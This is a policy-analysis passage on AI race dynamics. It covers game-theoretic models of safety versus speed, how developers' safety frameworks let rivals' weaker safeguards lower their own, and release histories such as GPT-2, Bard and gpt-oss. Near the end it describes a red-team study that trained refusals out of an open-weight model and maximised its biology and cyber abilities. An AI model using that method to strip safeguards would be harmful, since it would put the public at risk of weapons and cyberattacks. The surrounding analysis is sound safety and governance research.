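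The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If every team knows every capability, the chances rise to 67% and 83%, because the leading team then chooses only as much safety as it can without losing its lead.

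This result is awkward for a rolling baseline, which requires developers to study how capable their rivals are. But the race ends with the first AI, so there is no follower who could benefit from a baseline. With maximum enmity, second place is also worth nothing, so a developer in that position would gain nothing from releasing and would have little use for permission to use weaker safeguards.

Later work varied the trade-off between safety and performance. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need many rounds of work to reach the goal. Safe developers bear an extra cost each round. Unsafe ones avoid that cost and move faster, but take on a risk that falls only on them. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a disaster hurts everyone. Subsidies that bring developers' capabilities closer together backfire in this model if safety greatly reduces performance, because developers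 cut corners to win the closer race. Cheaper safeguards for followers could have a similar effect.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models players who each choose how tightly to restrict a technology, where tighter restrictions make it safer but weaker. In any equilibrium without random choices, all players choose the same restrictions, even if some fear catastrophe more than others. Competition can therefore lead developers to the same standard without a rule requiring them to compare themselves with rivals. A rolling baseline may sometimes only formalize what they would have done anyway.

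*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda, one of the economists who wrote the paper, explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This somewhat supports the concern about extra entrants, since a rolling baseline makes entry easier for followers.

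Tan (2025) extends this reasoning in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose a release carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which each developer loses 100. If a rival is about to release anyway, at the same risk, a developer expects to lose 10 whether it goes first or second, so only the difference in prizes affects its choice. In Tan's game, a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, and it widens the range of conditions in which developers release at an expected loss. The danger itself may therefore not hold back a first mover.

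The effects don't cancel out if waiting makes the rival's release less likely or less dangerous. In an earlier game by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan cites, both sides choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. For a race already under way, Tan recommends private liability for unsafe releases and a scheme in which the winner shares its prize. Like prize-sharing, a rolling baseline makes second place more attractive, but it does so by weakening safeguards.

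### When to release

The models above are mostly about how carefully to build. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preprint by Qi (2026), is about when to release. It models two firms whose AI systems become better and safer the longer they stay in development. The first to release gets the larger share of the market, which is 70% in the worked example. In that example, the best release time for society is 2.64, and a firm without rivals would release at 2.40. With a rival, competition pushes the first release toward 0.38, the time at which leading and following are worth the same.

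Those numbers follow from Qi's equations, but two of the proofs have gaps. Qi shows that both firms cannot release together before 2.40 in equilibrium, since either could gain by moving slightly earlier, but then describes an equilibrium in which both release at 0.38. The usual fix is to have one firm release at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. Qi also claims that a mandatory waiting period makes models worse because firms stop development early to enter the queue, but this does not follow from the algebra in the appendix. The cost of the delay multiplies both sides of the equation and cancels, so firms would finish their models on the same date as they would without the waiting period and release them later.

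Qi leaves out baselines, but one can add the discount as a bonus for the follower. If cheaper safeguards raised the follower's payoff by half, the first release in Qi's example would move from 0.38 to 0.68. This delay supports the idea that a rolling baseline can slow the leader, and the AI model would be better and safer by then. However, Qi assumes that harm falls as quality rises. That assumption fits harm from unreliable answers better than harm from weapons advice, where a better model may do more damage.

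Even without a discount, firms can have reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with similar technologies, each of which can release early or test privately first. An early release reveals whether the technology is safe, so a rival can learn from it at no risk to itself. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, judged by their joint profits. At still higher probabilities, neither releases early, which maximizes their joint profits. The analysis assumes that a firm can withdraw a product that proves unsafe, which is impossible with an open-weight model.

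*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research, and racing at full speed regardless is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both are possible. In one example, this middle range covers disaster rates between 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. At 0.9, both firms would be better off if both kept pace, but a firm that slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing earns slightly less than if it had raced too.

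Secrecy makes restraint harder here, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once and cannot respond to each other's choices. Which result applies better to AI developers depends on how quickly they can react to each other.

Safety research in Fudenberg and Koh's game is like a fixed baseline in one way, because no release can move it. A rolling baseline would advance with the leading model, however far that model was ahead of safety research. The game also assumes that only the leader's capability affects risk, which is the assumption most favorable to a rolling baseline. A firm that has fallen behind therefore adds no risk, and it races to catch up even in the cautious equilibrium.

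### Expecting rivals to be reckless

Where both restraint and racing are possible, the outcome can depend on what developers expect of each other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned of this problem for baselines that include models rivals have yet to release. Suppose two developers each have a model that would add 10 units of harm if released alone, the second release would add nothing, and no release may add more than 7 units. A developer that thinks its rival has a 40% chance of releasing calculates its expected marginal risk as 60% of 10, or 6 units, and may release. If it puts the chance at 20%, it calculates 8 units and may not release.

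If both developers start with an estimate of 40%, both release, and if both start at 20%, neither does. In either case, their estimates look accurate afterward. The same models under the same rule can therefore produce 10 units of harm or none, depending on the starting estimates.

Including expected models in a rolling baseline can also leave out harm that would otherwise be counted once. If two developers are each certain that the other will release its model, both will report zero, and neither assessment will include the 10 units of harm.

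Part of the mistake is using the wrong probability. A developer should compare releasing with holding back, so it needs the probability that its rival would release if it held back. A rival that would release only after someone else does is therefore no justification for going first. Suppose the rival is certain to follow a release but has only a 10% chance of going ahead alone. The developer's marginal risk is then 9 units, and the release fails the test.

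One experiment suggests that people react to a rival's recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more cautious at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter, but the data supported neither prediction.

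In an exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though less consistently. The researchers looked for these effects only after their main predictions had failed, so the results need to be replicated. No rule in the game lowered the safety standard after an opponent's unsafe move, so if the effect is real, one developer's carelessness could lead others to take risks even under a fixed baseline that nobody enforces.

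### Moving the baseline on purpose

A developer whose obligations depend on its rivals' models has a reason to exaggerate how dangerous those models are. In the release game, a follower's payoff rises by 5 if it persuades an assessor that the model already available is as dangerous as its own. This is an inference from the payoffs, and companies may have other reasons to be honest. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a similar incentive. A company that may proceed only when its estimated risk is low enough has a reason to produce low estimates, and the subjectivity of the process makes this easy to disguise. Under a rolling baseline, the company could also inflate the estimated risk of models already available.

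The same paper suggests that regulators check the estimates, that companies bring in outside assessors, and that different assessors estimate separate steps of an attack. Dividing the steps this way could also help with estimates of a rival's model, since no one assessor would control the final comparison. Sales material might provide another check, because a company that tells customers its rival's model is far behind should have trouble telling a regulator that the two are equally dangerous.

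A developer can gain from a rolling baseline without waiting for a rival by releasing in small steps. Suppose the first developer splits its release in two, and each half adds so little risk that safeguards costing 1 are enough. It pays 2 in total rather than 6, keeps 8 of its 10, and reaches its first customers sooner. Going second is worth only 3, so in this case the rolling baseline rewards speed. Excluding a developer's own models from its baseline would stop one company from doing this alone, but two companies could still take turns, each using the other's latest release as its baseline.

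A regulator could not simply ban gradual releases, because they are also a sensible precaution. In Qi's analysis, a firm that starts with a narrow release can learn about the risks before expanding, and a stronger first-mover advantage shortens the narrow stage. A gradual release is a real precaution only if the developer stops when the early results are bad.

A closed model with good safeguards adds little risk to the baseline. Publishing a model's weights can add more, because users who download the model can remove its safeguards. Suppose a follower gives up a profit of 3 by publishing its model, and this cuts the cost of complying with the rule for its next model from 6 to 1. It comes out 2 ahead. Its rivals get the same saving without giving up anything, so most developers would prefer that someone else publish. The incentive to publish is strongest for a company that is behind, earns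 little from selling access, and has other businesses that benefit from cheap AI.

Qi proposes a commercial motive for publishing model weights and applies it to Meta, which released its Llama models while trailing OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Qi's account, free models make it easier for customers to leave the leader, so the leader releases earlier to earn what it can before free models arrive. The publisher would also benefit from lower safety requirements. Excluding open-weight models from the baseline would remove that benefit, but the comparison would then ignore models that attackers can download.

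## What company safety policies say about rivals' models

By October 2025, the safety frameworks of at least six AI companies included some comparison with other developers' models. Some of these companies may lower their safeguards if a rival goes ahead with weaker ones. Others consider what existing tools can do, perhaps including rivals' models, when they decide whether a new model is dangerous.

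### What reviewers found in the frameworks

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they use, so readers often can't tell. A company could therefore drift from a fixed baseline to a rolling one without changing the wording of its policy. This strengthens the case for the paper's recommendation that developers name their baseline.

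Williams and colleagues reviewed the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025 and quoted the passages they found about competitors. Six companies compared themselves with competitors, though some only implied the comparison: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for it. The other seven companies, Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia and Shanghai AI Lab, made no such comparison. A company that never mentions rivals may still use a rolling baseline, since it may not have specified any baseline.

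Five of the six companies adopted their wording between February and April 2025, a few months after Anthropic broadened its own. The timing is weak evidence that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon copied it, because they were publishing their first frameworks in those months and had no earlier chance to include such a passage.

A broader review by the nonprofit SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so criteria that no AI company meets don't fully explain the low scores.

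Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. This is the most important result for baselines. Most companies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company with a stated maximum could take rivals' models into account and still have to stop when the total risk reached that maximum. Without one, finding that a new model adds little risk can be enough for the company to proceed. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a stated tolerance makes any later weakening visible. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and they warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its commitments together.

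Anthropic came first while its policy contained one of the broadest rival-based provisions, so a high score doesn't mean that a company ignores its rivals. The scores measure whether a framework includes certain commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the quality of those commitments and that scoring involves subjective judgment.

### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

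OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed provision. It tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

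OpenAI uses different baselines for different risks. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so a rival's release cannot bring OpenAI's model back below the threshold. The thresholds for self-improvement refer to OpenAI's own researchers and rate of progress in 2024. The High threshold for cybersecurity has no date and covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyber operations. If a rival's model has already removed a bottleneck, one could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists.

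OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for a model that has crossed a capability threshold if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has created or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The adjustment applies only to the same area of capability, so a rival's poorly safeguarded cybersecurity model would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

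Oddly, the clause applies even if the rival has not released its system. An unreleased model gives terrorists no help unless somebody steals it, so it hardly changes the baseline for misuse. OpenAI's main condition should prevent the company from mistakenly adjusting its safeguards in this case, because it may adjust them only if it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".

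The effect of this condition then depends on the word "meaningfully", which OpenAI does not define. Suppose five developers relax their safeguards one after another and each raises the overall risk by 4%. Each may honestly consider 4% too little to be meaningful, but together they raise the risk by about 22%. The condition would prevent this only if each developer counted the earlier increases along with its own.

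OpenAI also has to acknowledge publicly that it is making the adjustment. This is better than changing the standard quietly, because customers, regulators and other developers can object. But would-be attackers would learn from the announcement that two companies' models had become easier to misuse, and some of them might not have known about the rival's model before. A full assessment of the overall risk would have to include this effect.

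Finally, OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and to share information that supports this claim. It says this is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 10, and a careless rival releases a model at 2. OpenAI could then drop to 3, if its other conditions hold, but not to 2. If all other developers adopted the same rule, none would fall below the careless one, but all could end up just above it. This minimum is very low if the rival has published an open-weight model, because users can remove most of its safeguards.

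The same promise can also raise standards again. OpenAI says it will *keep* its safeguards above the rival's, so if the rival later moved from 2 to 6, OpenAI would have to move above 6. OpenAI would need to notice the change, and the framework sets no timetable for responding.

Rivals' models can also influence a release through OpenAI's ordinary safeguard review. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, including any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not apply the clause's conditions to this review, so the group could give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards, find OpenAI's planned safeguards sufficient, and recommend release without anyone announcing an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish the reasoning behind major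 deployments, but it may summarize or redact the published information about results and safeguards.

OpenAI added the clause in 2025; Williams and colleagues note that the company's first framework, from 2023, had nothing similar. The clause may yet be removed or reworded. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI wrote that upcoming models called for a broader approach than its current framework and that it would "evolve" the document. It supplied no new text and did not mention rivals' safeguards.

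OpenAI kept using the framework in the meantime. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a November safety report in which OpenAI still sorted its models into High and Critical. The clause therefore probably remains in force, although OpenAI could have kept its thresholds while rewriting other provisions.

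The fixed baseline for biological and chemical risk looks more secure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate 2026 document that explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union, repeats the comparison with the tools of 2021. It also confirms that OpenAI will keep using the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's exception and how it grew

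Anthropic started with a much narrower exception. According to Williams and colleagues, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped. AI would also have to be helpful for the defense, and Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with government authorities.

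In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a broader provision. It might now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic argued that it would then add little to the risk. The provision no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor or the catastrophe to be imminent. Anthropic also replaced the requirement to consult governments beforehand with commitments to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

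This wording remained in the May 2025 revision. It was looser than the clause OpenAI had published a month earlier. It let Anthropic act on a forecast, before the other developer had crossed any threshold, and did not commit Anthropic to staying more protective than that developer. Forecasts are a weak basis for lowering safeguards. If a company lowers its safeguards because it expects a rival to cross a threshold in two months, and the rival takes two years, the company alone adds the risk for most of that time.

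The larger change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the absolute risk of its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. That promise had never been quite unconditional, but the exceptions of 2023 and 2024 treated reckless rivals as a special case that might release Anthropic from its normal duties. Version 3.0 made other developers' behavior part of Anthropic's normal reasoning about what it could usefully do alone.

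Anthropic still reports the absolute risk from its models, though it now also considers marginal risk. If its case for going ahead depends on marginal risk, it has to disclose more, and its board has to approve the decision. Readers can then see both the total risk and the argument for accepting it. Suppose the company estimated a 3% chance of catastrophe from all developers' models together, and said that its own next model would raise this to 3.1%. Outsiders who saw only the increase of 0.1 percentage points would not know to object that 3% was already far too high.

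Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a fixed baseline, which also limits how far the company can argue from rivals' models. Even if a competitor has released a similar model, Anthropic has to admit that its own is above the threshold and then defend what it does next. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is similar, but its baseline has an earlier date.

### Whether it helps to stop alone

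Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem, in which a group would do better if all its members held back, but each member loses by holding back alone. A careful company that pauses alone bears all the losses from the pause and may barely reduce the danger.

How much one developer's pause reduces the danger depends on the kind of harm. In the earlier example of three independent 1% risks, the total falls by about a third, from 2.97% to 1.99%, if only one developer stops. If all three models can supply a weapon recipe equally well, one developer's pause doesn't reduce the risk. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, and a company that used it for both would be claiming too much.

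A careful company can also prevent accidents by drawing users away from less safe products. This is a reason to keep selling a model only if the model is well protected. A company that lowers its safeguards to stay competitive loses part of the benefit that justified staying in the market.

The hardest case is a company that does not yet have good safeguards and must either pause or go ahead without them. Defenders of Anthropic's position can argue that if it paused, it would lose revenue, researchers and influence over regulation, all of which it would need to make later models safer. They can also argue that a promise has little value if nobody expects the company to keep it. In Version 3.0, Anthropic at least tells the public that its actions depend on its rivals.

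Williams and colleagues accept part of this. They find it intuitively reasonable for a company to ask why it should spend time and money on safeguards that do not make the world appreciably safer. They add that competition is probably a further motive, though this motive appears in none of the frameworks. They wrote before version 3.0, but several of their objections apply to it. They also argue that high standards can help a company compete. A reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and staff, and a company that acts before a law requires it may have more say in how governments write the law. A strong record also protects the company's reputation if an accident happens. A company that lowers its safeguards risks losing these advantages and may provoke a public backlash against the industry. Williams and colleagues do not estimate how much these advantages are worth, so it is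 unclear whether they would cover the cost of a pause.

Every developer can also argue that stopping alone would be useless because the others would continue. If five companies each refuse to stop alone, none of them stops, even if all five would prefer a general pause. The argument may be correct for each company when it decides, but acting on it leaves all of them worse off. A company can escape this only by doing something that changes the others' decisions, such as supporting regulation or promising to stop if they stop. That is why Anthropic's earlier pledge to lobby the US government mattered.

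Williams and colleagues conclude that nobody should accept comparisons with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. They observe that an airline could hardly persuade its regulator to allow weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The analogy is a little unfair to AI companies, since a dangerous model that anyone can download reduces what other developers' filters can achieve, while one airline's crashes do not make another's precautions less effective. But the airline's regulator can also act against the competitor, and Anthropic says AI lacks such a regulator.

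### A promise that binds only the leader

In Appendix A of version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay in order to deal with serious risks, but only while it has a significant lead over other developers. This condition follows from the collective-action argument against stopping alone, which is that careless developers would get ahead. A leader can pause, at least for a while, without that happening.

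The promise also puts the burden of a rolling baseline on the first mover, which has to delay while it is ahead. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and needs eight months to finish the safeguards for a dangerous new model. If it waits three months and a competitor catches up, the promise no longer requires it to wait, although five months of safety work remain. Anthropic might still wait because of other parts of its policy or its own judgment. If it had been level with its competitor from the start, the promise would not have required any delay.

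The length of the delay depends on both how dangerous the company's model is and how far ahead the company is. With a lead of ten months, Anthropic would have finished the same safeguards with two months to spare. If its lead were only two weeks, it might not consider that significant, and then it would not have to delay.

A promise to wait until other developers catch up removes much of the reward for rushing to a dangerous capability, because the company cannot use its lead to win early customers. If every developer made this promise and kept it, getting there first would bring little commercial advantage, and the leader would have some time to work on safety. But once two or three developers have drawn level, nobody has a lead, and the promise does not require any of them to delay. A careless developer can therefore end the leader's delay by catching up.

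Anthropic also has to judge the size of its own lead, and it has an incentive to conclude that its rivals are close behind. Its sales material could help check that judgment too.

### How the other developers word it

The remaining companies wrote less about competitors. The table shows their wording as it stood in October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues.

| Developer | Date of text | Comparison with other models | What it affects |
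|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if a model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security | Protection of model weights |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without this particular model | Threshold |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers the help a model gives beyond current tools, including open-weight models | Threshold |
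| Amazon | February 2025 | Looks for material help beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search | Threshold |
| xAI | Not given | Not among the six companies with such a comparison | None listed |

Google DeepMind's provision is the easiest to defend. If anyone can download a model with the same abilities, a thief gains little by stealing Google's, so expensive protection against theft prevents little harm. This argument holds only if the abilities are the same. The company goes further elsewhere in the document, saying that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, which shows that such wording can become stricter as well as looser.

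Meta uses the purest form of a rolling baseline. A model counts as critical only if the catastrophe would not happen without it. Once two companies have models that can each enable the catastrophe, neither model counts as critical, because an attacker could use the other one. If Meta's test is read literally, it could turn out that no model in the world counts as critical even though several could enable the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, so this literal reading may be too harsh.

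They also notice that Meta's policy could affect other companies' safeguards. When a model falls below the critical threshold, Meta weighs its benefits as well as its risks in deciding how to release it. That may lead Meta to accept weaker safeguards, and companies that compare themselves with Meta could then lower theirs. Those companies would appear to be comparing only risks, but their decisions would also depend on Meta's judgment about benefits.

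Microsoft and Amazon say little more than that a model must add something to what people already have. Microsoft names open-weight models explicitly. Amazon's "existing tools" may or may not include other chatbots, and the only example it gives is internet search. Alaga and Chen complained about this sort of ambiguity. An assessor at Amazon could choose either a fixed or a rolling baseline and claim to have followed the policy.

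Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider other models when deciding whether their own model has crossed a risk threshold, while OpenAI does so mainly when deciding which safeguards to require afterwards. If OpenAI weakens its requirements for a dangerous model because of a rival's model, it must announce that it has done so. A company that makes the comparison when applying the threshold may never classify its model as dangerous, so it has no weakened safeguards to announce. OpenAI's provision may look worse to the public because its use is more visible, even though that visibility gives people more opportunity to object.

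### Three things a company would have to check

To responsibly match a rival's weaker safeguards, a company needs the three findings already described, about the rival's capability, the rival's safeguards and the total risk. Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks explains how a company would make these findings. All three must be right, so if a company is 80% sure of each and its errors are independent, it can be only 51% sure of the conclusion.

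Judging the rival's abilities is hard partly because developers use different tests, so scores from different companies' reports may not be comparable. When OpenAI tests its own models for dangerous capabilities, it uses a version that almost never refuses and the best supporting software available. It cannot normally do this with a competitor's closed model. If that model fails to give instructions for a weapon, the tester may not know whether it was unable to or refused. Companies have occasionally worked together on evaluations, which could help, but a reckless rival seems the least likely to take part.

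An error at this stage matters most if the company overestimates how dangerous the rival's model is. The company then lowers its safeguards in response to a danger that the rival's model doesn't pose, and its own model becomes the first that can really help an attacker.

Underestimating the rival's safeguards is more dangerous than overestimating them. One developer may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, while another gets the same level of protection from filters that catch dangerous exchanges. An outsider who looks only for filters would wrongly conclude that the first developer has no protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute has proposed methods, but it is unclear how many companies use them.

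The rival can also change its safeguards after the assessment. Suppose it releases a model with a broken filter in March and repairs the filter in April. A competitor that lowered its standards in March has based them on a weakness that no longer exists. A company that relied on the comparison would have to keep repeating it, and the cost might use up some of the savings from weaker safeguards.

The effect on total risk is the hardest part to settle. The company has to decide how large an increase would be meaningful, then work out which safeguards it can relax and by how much without exceeding that amount. For misuse, the answer depends on whether attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. For accidents and loss of control, Williams and colleagues think the total is even less likely to stay the same. A company could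 be justified in matching a rival's filters against weapons advice but not its weak protection against models that act on their own.

If OpenAI took its promise to "rigorously confirm" the facts literally, it could seldom invoke the clause against a closed model, because it would need the competitor's cooperation. A looser reading would make the promise rather empty. An open-weight model is easier to check, since anyone can remove its refusals and test what remains. The clause is therefore easiest to use after an open release, which is also when it is most justified, provided attackers can run the model.

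### From wording to conduct

A policy can show what a company has reserved the right to do and what outsiders might hold it to, but it is a much weaker guide to what the company will do under pressure. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks rely on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Even a precise rule leaves room for discretion. At OpenAI, for example, company leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though a board committee oversees those leaders.

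Companies can also be stricter than their policies require. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold to gather more evidence of safety, although its framework would have let it consider rivals' weaker safeguards. Such a decision may reflect caution, fear of an embarrassing accident or an expectation of new laws, and readers cannot tell which from the framework's wording.

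Changes in wording are somewhat more informative, because a company has to decide to make them. Anthropic moved from an emergency exception in 2023 to a general argument about rivals in 2026, which suggests that it came to see careless competitors as normal. But Stelling and colleagues warn that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. A company might rewrite a clause because it plans to invoke it, or because its lawyers want the text to match what the company already does.

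The clearest evidence would be OpenAI publicly acknowledging that it had lowered its requirements because of a named rival. Silence could mean that no rival has met the conditions, that OpenAI could not confirm the facts, or that a rival's weak safeguards influenced the Safety Advisory Group's ordinary review, where the framework does not require an announcement.

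## What developers did after a rival's release

If developers treat a rival's release as permission for their own, they should sometimes cite rivals' models when defending a release, or move faster and weaken their safeguards once a rival has released a model. OpenAI did cite rivals' models in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss. A year later, it slowed the release of Astra, a far more dangerous model, for reasons unrelated to rivals. In the preceding months, Anthropic had built a model with strong hacking abilities and limited who could use it, and competitors had started to catch up.

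### GPT-2 and Google's chatbot

The argument predates safety frameworks. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it worried about misuse such as mass-produced fake news. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In making these decisions, OpenAI considered how likely others were to reproduce the model, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. That month, two computer scientists from Brown University put their own full-size copy online. It is hard to say how much the copies influenced OpenAI's decisions, because OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which would have favored release under a fixed baseline too.

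Google's response to ChatGPT is better evidence that a rival can change how much risk a company accepts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google had similar technology but had been slow to release it. In January 2023, the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would take when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February and opened it to users in March.

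Google sped up Bard's release because it was afraid of losing business to ChatGPT. It did not argue that Bard was harmless because ChatGPT already existed, and the risks it had in mind were mostly wrong or offensive answers. No AI company had published a safety framework yet, so no baseline rule could have caused Google to move faster. A competitor's release can therefore speed up a cautious company even when marginal risk plays no part in the decision. A fixed baseline might not have stopped Google either, since a company under that much pressure can also revise how much risk it tolerates.

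### gpt-oss and the models it was compared with

gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The company had expected to release it early in the summer of 2025. According to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, chief executive Sam Altman then postponed it for more safety tests, because weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. OpenAI released it in August.

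The tests included a study by OpenAI researchers, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch. The approach was unusual because developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, which is a poor measure of risk when anyone can retrain the model.

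They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that involve breaking into a system to find hidden text.

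Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally stronger than the open models, though often only slightly. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, was slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols, and was clearly ahead of all three on a new troubleshooting test. On four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

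Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models, and they say the results contributed to the decision to release it. OpenAI therefore openly took a rival's earlier release into account and used numbers to make the comparison. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave this comparison more weight than in previous OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little about an open model after releasing it.

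OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions, only the second of which involves a comparison with other open models. The first was whether attackers could retrain the model to reach the High threshold for biological and chemical or cyber risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that attackers could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI found that on most tests some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

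For biology, the High threshold uses a fixed baseline (the tools available in 2021), while the comparison with other open models uses a rolling one. gpt-oss passed both tests, so its release doesn't show which one OpenAI would have followed if they had disagreed, as they would for a model above the High threshold but no better than Kimi K2. OpenAI also didn't need its adjustment clause, which applies only to models that have crossed a threshold.

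The study's baseline favored OpenAI in one way and worked against it in another. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from the public version by tricking it. This comes close to assuming that o3's safeguards do nothing, so it makes gpt-oss appear to add less to what attackers could already do. But the researchers did not retrain the three Chinese models to be dangerous, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models.

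The baseline also changed while the work was under way. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after the SecureBio analysis was finished, so its tests include only DeepSeek's model.

OpenAI added some safeguards. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data and cut several biological datasets by about half, although the model did as well on biology as one trained without those cuts. It also delayed the launch. None of this resembles a developer relaxing its precautions because a rival had been careless.

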